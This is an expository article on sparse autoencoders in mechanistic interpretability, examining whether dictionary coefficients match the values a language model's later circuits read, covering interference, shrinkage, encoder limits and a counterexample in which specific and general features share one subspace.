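# Do sparse autoencoder coefficients match the values a model's circuits read?

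## What is a dictionary coefficient, and what should it match?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a weighted sum of learned directions. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's outputs by describing the steps that compute them. They use the weights in the sum, called coefficients, either to describe how much of each direction the state contains or to represent variables that later layers use in their computations. The second use needs more evidence because it depends on what the later layers do, and SAEs are usually trained without taking those layers into account.

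### What a layer holds

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer is the activation vector, written a(x) for an input x. In a transformer, the dominant architecture for language models, each layer adds to this vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions. First, an attention module, which moves information between tokens, adds its output. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately, adds its own. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components, a running total called the residual stream.

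The MLP shows most plainly what it means for a later computation to "read" the vector. Its output is

W_out σ(W_in a + c) + c′

where c and c′ are constants and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of W_in belongs to one neuron. The neuron takes the inner product of its row with the activation vector, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. That single number is all the neuron receives about the token. The row is a read-out direction, and the number is a read-out value. Attention modules start in the same way, with linear maps of the same vector.

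Many neurons in such a network respond to mixtures of unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as units for explaining it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little.

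Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in small networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it represented more of them, using overlapping directions. Overlap does less harm when features are rarely active, as an example from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, shows. Suppose three features have directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If only one feature is active, the read-outs for the other two are negative, and a ReLU sets them to zero, so all three values are recovered exactly. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that state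 from one in which no feature is active.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons that fire for several features are weak evidence for it, since they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. The loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours a neuron that fires for two, although nothing is in superposition.

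### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer does store many features as directions, with only a few active at a time, then a large enough sample of activation vectors might reveal the directions. An SAE attempts this with two maps, an encoder and a decoder:

z(x) = σ(W_enc a(x) + b_enc)

â(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

An SAE's units are called latents, and its encoder produces one coefficient z_i(x) for each. Column i of W_dec is latent i's decoder direction d_i, so the reconstruction â(x) is a constant plus the sum of z_i(x) d_i over all latents. Training minimises the squared distance between a(x) and â(x), with a penalty or constraint that keeps most coefficients at zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP layer of 512 neurons. Later work trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

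The number of latents with a nonzero coefficient on a given input is called L0. It is the quantity that researchers want to keep small, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The main variants differ in how they get round this:

- The original recipe penalises the L1 norm, which is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest encoder outputs on each input and sets the rest to zero, so that L0 cannot exceed k.
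- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged, and uses approximate gradients to train against L0 itself.

The choice of sparsity method affects the coefficients. An L1 penalty pushes them toward zero, so they come out too low even when a feature is clearly present. This effect is called shrinkage, and TopK avoids it. The scale of the coefficients is also partly a convention. Trainers of L1 autoencoders usually fix every decoder direction at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate, without changing the reconstruction. A coefficient of 3 can therefore be interpreted only relative to the training method that produced it, and a later neuron's weights don't depend on that method.

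One argument that SAE coefficients should resemble what the network can use is that the encoder, with one linear map and one simple nonlinearity, has about the same power as an MLP layer. Classical dictionary methods search for the best sparse code for each vector, often over many iterations, and Bricken and colleagues worried that such methods were "too strong" and might recover features the model cannot reach. Limiting the encoder's power for this reason seems reasonable, though Shi and colleagues point out that researchers who later repeated the argument did not test it. The argument also concerns only the form of the encoder. Two computations of the same form can read along quite different directions, and the encoder's directions are trained for reconstruction and sparsity. Bricken and colleagues said openly that their training did not use a direction's effect on the model's output, so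 those effects could serve as an independent check.

For the same reason, many researchers now call the SAE's unit a "latent" and keep "feature" for what it is supposed to capture. Shi and colleagues follow this usage. They cite a caution from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that many latents probably overlap and that a dictionary of 30 million latents would not show that a model has 30 million features.

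### Coefficient, read-out value, causal effect

Suppose two features have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and are active at strengths 2 and 1. The activation vector is 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8), and a perfect SAE returns the coefficients 2 and 1.

Suppose a later neuron reads along b = (1, 0), the same direction as d₁, so its read-out value is ⟨b, a⟩ = 2.6. The extra 0.6 is interference, the part of the read-out value that comes from the other feature. If the neuron subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, it outputs 1.6. Subtracting 2d₁ from the activation vector lowers the read-out value to 0.6 and the output to zero, so the first feature's causal effect on this neuron is 1.6. If the neuron subtracted 3 instead of 1, its output would be zero with or without the feature, so the causal effect would be zero even though the coefficient would still be 2 and the read-out value 2.6.

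The coefficient thus depends on the dictionary. The read-out value, ⟨b_i, a(x)⟩, depends on the activation vector and the later weights, but not on the SAE. The causal effect depends on everything downstream and on exactly what the experimenter changes.

A coefficient and a read-out value can be equal even when features overlap. In the same example, a neuron that reads along (1, −0.75) receives exactly 2, because its direction is perpendicular to d₂. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines two vectors for each feature, one that represents it and one that probes for it. Accurate reading requires a feature's probe vector to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors may overlap one another heavily. This distinction would help explain why a latent's encoder weights and decoder direction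 often differ, and neither has to be the feature's "true" direction. An encoder row is also a read-out direction, but one learned by training the SAE.

In real models, a property can be easy to read out but have little causal effect. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), as described by Shi and colleagues, found single neurons that detect French text. Ablating one such neuron (removing its contribution) raised the loss by 8 percent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 percent in one with 6.9 billion. Many properties of the input can be read linearly even from networks with random, untrained weights, so a successful probe may pick up something that the trained network never uses.

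Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. Claims that some decoder can recover a feature's value rank near the bottom. Claims that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the stated pathway rank higher. The top level is mechanistic faithfulness, which requires an account in terms of features to correctly predict the results of changes it was not fitted to. Evidence for one level does not automatically support claims at another. For example, an SAE's low reconstruction error does not show that the model uses its features causally.

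### Three assumptions behind the sum

Treating coefficients as the network's variables requires three assumptions. We write c_i(x) for the value of feature i, where a feature is a variable that the model's later computations use.

- **Scalar features:** the value of each feature on an input is a single number, c_i(x).
- **Linear reading:** for each feature there is a direction b_i such that ⟨b_i, a(x)⟩ is close to c_i(x).
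- **Additivity:** the activation vector is the sum of c_i(x) d_i over all the features that the layer represents.

Writers often conflate these assumptions under the name "linear representation hypothesis". Elhage and colleagues treated linear reading as a benefit that comes with linear representation. Garg and colleagues later separated the two and proved that linear reading requires a wider layer. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that an early version of the hypothesis included the scalar assumption, that features are one-dimensional, and that later work refuted this assumption. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume additivity most openly. They postulate that the representation equals a matrix of directions times a sparse list of feature values, and that the list is recoverable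 from the representation. They then derive predictions from the postulate and test them.

Additivity means that the directions for all the variables the circuits use, each weighted by the value the circuits receive, add up to a(x). A well-trained SAE's reconstruction is a sum of directions that comes close to a(x), but this does not establish additivity, because every vector is a sum of some set of directions. The individual neurons already give an exact sum, and nobody concludes from this that neurons are the right variables.

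Even if features are scalars and circuits read them linearly, the features need not sum to the activation vector. One circuit may read part of the vector along directions for particular animals, while another reads the same part along directions for general attributes such as size or furriness. A linear read-out can recover each of these values as a single number, but the sum of all the directions, scaled by their values, can still overshoot the vector.

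### From coefficients to a circuit graph

A circuit graph represents a computation as nodes joined by edges. In graphs built from dictionaries, the nodes are latents and each edge carries the contribution of an earlier node to a later one. The simplest edge weight comes from putting the SAE's reconstruction into a later read-out:

⟨b_j, a(x)⟩ = Σ_i z_i(x) ⟨d_i, b_j⟩ + ⟨b_dec, b_j⟩ + ⟨a(x) − â(x), b_j⟩

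The weight of the edge from latent i to computation j is z_i(x) ⟨d_i, b_j⟩. In the two-feature example, the neuron reading along (1, 0) has incoming edges with weights 2 from the first feature and 0.6 from the second. The equation's last term is the contribution of an error node, which carries whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses this edge weight with the encoder vector of a later latent as b_j. The inner product ⟨d_i, b_j⟩ is then fixed once training ends, and only z_i(x) varies with the input. In a full transformer, the path from one latent to another also runs through attention and normalisation. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues hold both fixed at their values on the prompt under study, and replace the MLPs with transcoders, sparse networks that predict a layer's output from its input.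 Every direct path is then linear, and a node's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold is applied. About a hundred latents are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graphs, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth.

The edges, the constant and the error term add up to the correct total for any dictionary, even a bad one, because the error node absorbs the remainder. A correct total is therefore no evidence for any single edge. The dictionary determines only how the total is divided among named causes, so researchers want the nodes to be the model's own variables. If a neuron responds to one variable, and the dictionary contains that variable at the right value, a reader of the graph can see what the neuron responds to. With other nodes, the graph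 may divide the same total among several variables that play no part in the computation.

The match matters in practice because we want to predict what a model will do. Sharkey and colleagues say we understand a network's decisions when we can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as control. Bricken and colleagues wanted a decomposition that would let them change behaviour predictably by changing a few feature values. Matching the original model's outputs is too weak a test for either purpose. The substitute model of Ameisen and colleagues, with its error terms included, reproduces those outputs exactly on the chosen prompt. They warn that it may still work by different mechanisms, so they perturb both models to check.

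Researchers have not settled whether networks have variables of this kind. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Sharkey and colleagues add that dictionary directions belong to the activations that a network's mechanisms act on, not to the mechanisms themselves. A convenient description may be enough for flagging texts on a certain topic, but not for building a circuit graph, because drawing an edge means claiming that the network computes one quantity from another.

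## How close can a coefficient come to the value a circuit reads?

Suppose that a layer satisfies all three assumptions, and that a researcher already has the right dictionary, with one latent per feature and the correct coefficient for each. A later neuron still receives a read-out value, not one of those coefficients. If the activation vector is the sum of z_j d_j, and the neuron reads feature i along b_i, it receives

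⟨b_i, a⟩ = Σ_j z_j ⟨b_i, d_j⟩ = z_i ⟨b_i, d_i⟩ + Σ_{j≠i} z_j ⟨b_i, d_j⟩

The term with z_i is the signal, and the sum over the other features is interference. When coefficients are positive, another feature j raises the read-out value if ⟨b_i, d_j⟩ is positive and lowers it if negative. Shi and colleagues add a residual term for any part of a real activation vector that the features don't explain. The neuron receives exactly z_i if ⟨b_i, d_i⟩ equals 1 and the other terms sum to zero.

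### Decoder directions and read-out directions

If the features with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) are both active at strength 1, the activation vector is (1.6, 0.8). Projecting this vector onto either decoder direction gives 1.6, which is the feature's own strength of 1 plus 0.6 of interference from the other feature. The read-out directions b₁ = (1, −0.75) and b₂ = (0, 1.25) each give exactly 1, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's decoder direction. A decoder direction can serve as a read-out direction without interference only if it is perpendicular to every other feature's decoder direction.

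The two exact read-out directions remove interference, but they have length 1.25, so they also amplify any residual in the activation vector by a quarter. If the decoder directions are unit vectors with overlap (inner product) ρ, the exact read-outs in their plane have length 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 3.2 at an overlap of 0.95. Training may therefore favour a read-out that lets some interference through.

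When a layer has more features than dimensions, no set of read-out directions removes all interference, but some sets do much better than others. Shi and colleagues compare read-outs for m features in n dimensions, assuming that the features are uncorrelated, have equal variance, and have directions spread as evenly as possible. Under these assumptions, reading along the decoder directions gives m/n times the mean squared error of the best linear read-outs, or sixteen times the error for a layer with sixteen features per dimension.

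Garg and colleagues construct a case in which each feature's decoder direction is almost perpendicular to its read-out direction. They start with nearly perpendicular vectors, one per feature, and use each as both decoder and read-out direction. They then add one long shared vector to every decoder direction, and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every read-out direction. These additions barely change any of the products ⟨b_i, d_j⟩, so reading still works, but all the decoder directions now point almost the same way, as do all the read-out directions.

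This construction needs long vectors. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all the vectors have length close to one and the reading errors are small, each feature's two directions must nearly coincide, and different features must have nearly perpendicular directions. SAE trainers often fix the length of the decoder directions, but they rarely fix the length of the encoder rows and don't control a later neuron's weights, so we can't assume the directions are arranged this way.

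### How much room linear reading takes

Garg and colleagues call additivity "linear representation" and linear reading "linear accessibility". Linear accessibility requires every read-out value to be within some error ε of the feature's value on every allowed input. They ask how many dimensions n each property requires when there are m features with values between −1 and 1 and at most k are active at once.

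If any decoding method is allowed, a width of n = O(k log(m/k)) is enough to recover the coefficients of m features when k are active together, where O(…) means "at most a constant times". This result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse lists of numbers from a few linear measurements. For each vector, the decoder searches for the list with the smallest L1 norm that reproduces the vector exactly. Fixed linear read-outs with a given error ε require at least a constant times (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and O(k² log m) dimensions are enough. For a fixed k, both widths grow only with the logarithm of m, so a layer can hold exponentially many features. As k increases, the width needed for linear read-outs grows roughly as k², compared with roughly k for the compressed sensing decoder.

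The proof that O(k² log m) dimensions are enough uses random directions. Each feature gets a vector with entries ±1/√n, chosen by coin flips, which is used for both decoding and reading. The inner product of two such vectors is an average of n coin flips, so it is very likely to be small. With n around (log m)/μ², all pairs have inner products below μ. In the worst case, k active features all shift a read-out value in the same direction, by up to kμ in total. Setting μ = ε/k keeps this error within ε and makes n around k²(log m)/ε².

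To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues use the products ⟨b_i, d_j⟩ rather than overlaps between decoder directions, which can be large without doing any harm. They put these products into an m × m matrix. Accurate reading requires diagonal entries near 1 and small entries elsewhere. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a matrix this close to the identity must have high rank, but this one has rank at most n because each b_i and d_j has only n components. The same holds for any large part of the matrix. So if the layer is too narrow, every group of about m/4k features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that some feature has at least 2k such partners. At least k of them shift its read-out value in the same direction, so an input that activates those k shifts the value by more than ε.

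Garg and colleagues prove that a neuron's bias and activation function do not change the scaling, even though they can cut off small interference. Suppose each feature is either on or off, and the neuron's output must be positive exactly when its feature is on. If the activation function is increasing, the inner product must then be above some threshold when the feature is on and below it otherwise. The same lower bound applies to this easier task. An SAE encoder with a ReLU also has this form, so it is subject to the same limit as the neurons it is meant to imitate.

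*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares linear and non-linear recovery for a million features, 100 of them active. Non-linear recovery would take about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical transformer layer has 4,096. These figures assume that the unknown constants equal 1. They also fall outside the range where Garg and colleagues prove their bound. For the bound to apply to these numbers, the error tolerance would have to be above 2.2, even though the values never exceed 1. The figures therefore suggest that linear recovery needs more dimensions, but they do not establish a limit for any real model.

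### Typical inputs instead of the worst one

The k² comes from guarding against every possible combination of active features, including those whose interference all points the same way. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, drops that requirement. Fix any one set of k active features, and then draw all the directions at random. The interference terms now have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows like √k instead of k. Without noise, all m read-out values stay within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

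n ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The width now grows in proportion to k, the number of active features. For a million features, 100 active, an error of 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 15,000 dimensions, while the worst-case guarantee for random directions gives about 2.6 million. With 20 active features, the formula gives about 3,100, which fits in a layer of 4,096. In Vompa's simulations, a Gaussian approximation that predicts fewer failures than this formula came close to the observed failure rate where failures were rare.

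The guarantee also implies that most possible errors are false alarms, in which an inactive feature appears active. When k features are active, each active feature receives interference from the other k − 1 and each inactive feature from all k, and inactive features vastly outnumber active ones.

How far this applies to language models depends on whether the directions of their features are unrelated to which features occur together, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. The interference between them can then help a later layer, because each feature is evidence for the other, but it is misleading for "Christmas in July". Vompa calls the connection to the mechanics of language models speculative.

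A ReLU can also help on typical inputs, even though it can't improve the worst case. Shi and colleagues consider two on-off features stored in one dimension, along +1 and −1, so the activation *a* is the first value minus the second. ReLU(*a*) and ReLU(−*a*) recover both values exactly unless both features are active, when *a* is zero and both seem absent. If each feature is independently active on 1 percent of inputs, this decoder explains about 99 percent of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder explains half, however rare the features are. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) introduces the term "non-linear superposition" for features that a non-linear decoder can recover accurately but no linear decoder can.

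The low linear score is compatible with small errors, because a rarely active feature has little variance, and slight interference on the many inputs where it is inactive can outweigh that variance. A neuron with a negative bias can remove this interference, but the bias also reduces the neuron's output when the feature is active.

An SAE can handle such opposite pairs badly even when its directions are right. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that squeezed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. A TopK SAE found a matching decoder direction for all 22. But two of these features each had a partner stored in almost exactly the opposite direction, and the SAE learned only one latent for each pair. The latent lay along the same line as the feature (absolute cosine above 0.999), but its coefficient was zero on all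 500 inputs in which the feature was active. The encoder passes only positive values, so the latent responded only to the partner. A later neuron reading along the opposite direction could still detect the feature. Forcing the latent to a negative value also switched the feature on in the toy network's output, so the latent could steer the feature even though it was useless for monitoring it.

### Shrinkage

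The L1 penalty introduces an error even when a single feature is active and nothing interferes. Let the activation vector be c d, where d has length one, and let the SAE reconstruct it as z d. The squared error is (c − z)², so training minimises

(c − z)² + λz

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The derivative with respect to z is −2(c − z) + λ, which is zero at z = c − λ/2. If c is smaller than λ/2, the best coefficient is zero.

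The penalty subtracts a constant, so no single scale factor can undo it. With λ = 0.4, a feature at strength 2 gets the coefficient 1.8, a loss of 10 percent, and a feature at strength 0.5 gets 0.3, a loss of 40 percent. If two latents with overlap ρ are both active, the penalty subtracts λ/(2(1 + ρ)) from each, which is 0.125 instead of 0.2 when ρ = 0.6. A feature at a given strength can therefore have different coefficients depending on what else is active, even when projecting onto a later neuron's read-out direction would give the same value both times.

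Researchers have tried several remedies. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) lists fine-tuning the SAE without its penalty and using differently shaped penalties. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that an encoder both detects which features are present and estimates their strength. The penalty is necessary for detection but only biases the estimates, so a gated SAE separates the two tasks and applies the penalty, as far as possible, only to detection. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs avoid the problem because a smaller coefficient does not lower their loss.

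*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) contains a direct test. The researchers kept the decoder and the encoder's selection of active latents fixed, then searched for the positive coefficients that best reconstructed the vector. The coefficients of ReLU SAEs tended to rise, and those of TopK SAEs did not. Bal repeated the test on the toy network with about four active latents per input. The L1 SAE's coefficients rose by 22.5 percent on average, which removed 91 percent of its squared error, while the TopK coefficients changed by −0.05 percent. In the original test, the correction closed only part of the reconstruction gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs, so the ReLU models had other problems besides shrinkage.

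A method can reduce shrinkage and still produce coefficients that measure strength poorly. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post, proposes passing each coefficient through a tanh function, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and letting the decoder vectors have any length. In GPT-2, this brought the reconstructions much closer in length to the original vectors. But noise added during training pushes the coefficients toward 0 or 1, so they carry little information about strength. The dictionary also contained pairs of latents with almost identical directions, and the post's author suggests that each pair represents one direction at different strengths.

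### One pass or a search for each input

An SAE encoder computes the coefficients for each vector in one quick pass, using weights learned from many examples, instead of running a separate search for each vector. The amortisation gap is how much accuracy this loses compared with the best sparse code for the same input. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt, 2024) proves that the gap cannot be zero if a layer with n dimensions stores more than n features and two or more of them can be active together. The encoder's linear step can produce only an n-dimensional range of outputs, and the simple nonlinearity after it does not restore what is missing for every sparse combination.

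The researchers measured the gap in a small synthetic case with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features. Their score pairs each true feature with a learned latent and averages the correlations. Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, the score is a poor measure of shrinkage. When the researchers supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10 percent higher than the SAE encoder. Optimising the coefficients separately for each input, starting from the SAE's own, scored highest. On GPT-2 activations, a deeper encoder reduced the normalised error from 0.062 to 0.051. Both encoders used about 40 active latents, and the deeper encoder's latents were about as easy to interpret. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-2 itself uses what the deeper encoder finds.

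In tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, replacing the SAE's one-pass encoder with an iterative solver left the coefficients inaccurate because the learned directions were mostly wrong. They used synthetic data for which they knew the true directions. They trained SAEs, froze the learned dictionaries, and computed the coefficients with the encoder, with the solver starting from zero, and with the solver starting from the encoder's output. All three methods scored between about 0.15 and 0.4 on the same kind of correlation measure. The solver scored 0.95 or higher with the true dictionary, so it was good enough to recover the coefficients when the directions were right. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the coefficients and updating the directions, scored about 0.75 to 0.95 at the smaller sizes.

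| Dictionary | How the coefficients were found | Correlation with true values |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by an SAE | SAE encoder | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | Solver for each input | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by the classical method | Solver for each input | about 0.75–0.95, falling to 0.3 with 10,000 features |
| True directions | Solver for each input | 0.95 or higher |

The TopK SAE was an exception at small scale. With 100 features, its decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and it scored about 0.87 even on feature combinations missing from its training data. With 5,000 features, neither the SAEs nor the classical method found the right directions. On inputs with ten active features, the TopK SAE activated about ten latents, but only 3 percent of them were correct. Re-fitting the coefficients of the chosen latents can't fix latents that represent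 the wrong thing. It had corrected most of the L1 error in Bal's toy network, but it made the results worse here.

Two details make the conclusion less general. In a wider set of comparisons, the solver did consistently outperform the SAE encoder, mostly on new combinations of features, so inference also contributes to the failure. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90 percent of their latents in some of the experiments, so their activations were barely sparse, and a stronger sparsity penalty might have given them better dictionaries. A separate question is whether a real model has a single correct dictionary.

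Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained classifiers on coefficients from Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 95.8 percent with coefficients from the classical method, 94.6 percent with those from the TopK SAE, and 95.6 percent with the raw activation vectors. These differences are small, and a probe's accuracy does not show which information the model itself uses.

Some newer SAEs build a short search for coefficients into the encoder. Vompa tried two of them on the language model Qwen3-4B and measured how much the model's loss rose when reconstructions replaced the activation vectors. Loss rose by 0.10 with an ordinary TopK SAE, by 0.13 with one that revised its coefficients in 16 rounds, and by 0.04 with an encoder based on matching pursuit, which picks the best-fitting latent, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the remainder. Vompa attributes the advantage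 of matching pursuit to the few extremely large coefficients in language models, which this method removes first.

A smaller rise in loss does not mean that the individual coefficients are right. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that matching pursuit never revises a coefficient after setting it, so the coefficient of the first latent it picks includes part of the contribution of any overlapping latent. For example, if two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) each have a true strength of 1, the activation vector is (1.6, 0.8). Even with the correct directions, matching pursuit gives the first latent 1.6, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.8), and then gives the second latent 0.64.

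## Can one dictionary hold both specific and general features?

Interference and shrinkage distort coefficients even when a dictionary's directions are correct. Another problem arises when a network's circuits read the same part of an activation vector both for specific things and for their general properties. There may then be no sparse dictionary that gives every feature the right coefficient, even if each feature has a single value that some circuit reads accurately. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, constructed an example of this to show that additivity does not follow from scalar features and linear reading.

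### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Suppose a language model has a feature for each of a thousand animals, such as elephant, giraffe and parrot, and only a few of these features are active at a time. The animal features' directions lie in a fifty-dimensional subspace. The model also has fifty attribute features, such as size, furriness and tail length, whose directions span the same subspace. Each animal's direction is therefore a weighted sum of the attribute directions, with weights that match the animal's attributes.

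Some circuits read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, for example to infer that a furry animal may be a problem for people with allergies. Circuits unrelated to animals may also read the size direction, since houses and economies have sizes too.

A model's circuits can read both the specific animal and its general attributes. Suppose all directions have length one, the attribute directions are perpendicular to one another, and the animal directions are random. The squares of the elephant's fifty attribute weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/√50, or 0.14. Two animals typically overlap by about the same amount, and even the closest of the other 999 usually overlaps with the elephant by only about 0.4. For most animals, a neuron with a threshold of 0.5 can therefore detect that animal without false alarms,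 provided only one animal is active at a time. The attribute circuits receive the exact weights because the attribute directions are perpendicular.

When the input mentions an elephant, this part of the activation vector is the elephant direction. We can write it as one animal feature with the value 1, or as a sum of fifty attribute features with the values that the attribute circuits receive. Each version equals the elephant direction, so adding them together double counts it and gives a vector twice as long.

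The animal sum has to use 1 for the elephant and 0 for the other animals, as a circuit with a threshold would. The raw inner products with the other animals are small, but there are so many that adding up all thousand animal directions, each weighted by its raw inner product, would give about twenty times the vector.

A dictionary can still contain all 1,050 directions. If we halve every value, for instance, the sum is correct again, but the coefficients no longer match the values the circuits receive. A circuit graph built on these coefficients would attribute about half of each circuit's input to the wrong set of features.

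### A bear in two dimensions

Three features in a plane are enough to produce the same problem. Let size have the direction (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and bear (0.8, 0.6). For the input "bear", the activation vector a is (0.8, 0.6). A circuit that reads the bear direction receives 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, one that reads size receives 0.8, and one that reads furriness receives 0.6. If we use these three values as coefficients, the weighted sum of the directions is (0.8, 0.6) + (0.8, 0) + (0, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2), which is 2a.

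The coefficients that do rebuild a all have the form

bear: λ, size: 0.8(1 − λ), furriness: 0.6(1 − λ)

where λ is the share of the vector that the dictionary assigns to the bear. The bear coefficient matches its read-out value only if λ = 1, and the other two match only if λ = 0.

| | Bear | Size | Furriness | Resulting vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-out values | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2a |
| Coefficients with λ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | a |
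| Coefficients with λ = ½ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | a |
| Coefficients with λ = 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | a |

A better encoder can't help. It could output 1, 0.8 and 0.6, but the decoder would then produce a vector twice as long as it should be.

Halving the length of all three decoder directions lets the coefficients 1, 0.8 and 0.6 rebuild the bear, but it makes the reconstructions of other objects wrong. The activation vector for a large house might be (1, 0), with a size of 1, and a half-length size direction would rebuild only half of it. To rebuild houses and furry rugs correctly, the size and furriness latents need full-length decoder directions. Those two latents then rebuild the bear on their own, so the bear latent's decoder direction would have to be zero.

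This argument assumes that the bear latent is inactive for houses and rugs. If its coefficient were the raw inner product on every input, which is 0.8 for the house, suitable decoder directions would exist. But in the full example, nearly all 1,050 latents would then be active whenever the subspace was in use, so the dictionary would no longer be sparse. Peng and colleagues' definition excludes dictionaries like the one in the bear example because it doesn't allow a few directions to cancel out, and bear minus 0.8 size minus 0.6 furriness is zero.

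Many sets of coefficients rebuild the vector equally well, so the sparsity penalty determines which set is used. The L1 norm of the bear's coefficients is λ + 1.4(1 − λ) = 1.4 − 0.4λ, which is smallest at λ = 1. The number of active latents is also smallest at λ = 1, where only one is active. The difference is much larger in the full example, where the fifty attribute weights of a typical animal have an L1 norm of about 5.6, compared with 1 for the animal latent. A penalty on the sum of squares would instead be smallest at λ = ½. None of these penalties depends on which circuits read the vector.

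With an L1 penalty, the size latent has a coefficient of 0 for the bear, although a circuit reads a size of 0.8. The same latent has a coefficient of 1 for the large house, so a researcher who examined the inputs that activate it would take it for a sensible size detector. But anyone who used it to monitor the sizes the model represents would miss the bear's size.

### Is the elephant a feature at all?

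Online commenters on Bushnaq's example mainly disagreed about whether the animals count as features. One of them, chanind, argued with support from others that if the elephant direction is only a sum of attributes, the attributes are the basic units. On this view, "elephant" is just a name for attributes that often occur together, and a good dictionary should learn the attributes and ignore the combination.

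This objection disputes the premise that the model has a thousand animal features, and it holds under one definition of a feature. This part of the layer has only fifty features if features are the independent quantities from which a layer builds its vectors. Bushnaq assumed instead that features are the variables that later computations use. Under that definition, a circuit that looks up facts about elephants makes the elephant value a feature, whatever other directions combine to form its direction. He added that every feature is a combination of neurons, so chanind's reasoning would imply that a network has no features besides its neurons. The second definition is the relevant one for whether coefficients match the values that circuits read.

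Another critic accepted that the elephant combination is special, because circuits throughout the model would detect it. The critic still thought that "grey and big and mammal" and so on was a faithful but tedious account of what such a circuit reads. This seems arithmetically right, since the fifty contributions add up to the correct total. But a researcher who saw fifty small inputs, none much larger than ordinary interference, would have trouble recognising an elephant detector.

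chanind also asked why ordinary dictionary learning should fail here, since an L1 penalty can recover the right features even when there are more directions than dimensions. That would undercut the conclusion while leaving the premises alone, but it doesn't work. Compressed sensing recovers a sparse list of values that generated the vector. The full list of animal and attribute values generates twice the vector, and it isn't sparse, because most attributes are nonzero for any animal. The L1 solution for the bear is a correct sparse code that contains the wrong value for size.

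### Tiny elephants and new facts

Bushnaq argued that even if an elephant is defined by its attributes, the layer can represent a tiny or pink one by adding an attribute to the animal, though this causes some interference. Suppose the elephant's weight on size is 0.14 and "tiny" subtracts one unit of size. The elephant circuit then receives 0.86 instead of 1, and the size circuit receives −0.86, so both can still respond correctly. In the worst case, seven such changes would cancel the elephant's value almost completely. Layers with random feature directions have a similar limit. The layer could also store "tiny elephant" as a new animal with its own direction, which would make sense if the model had separate facts to look up about it.

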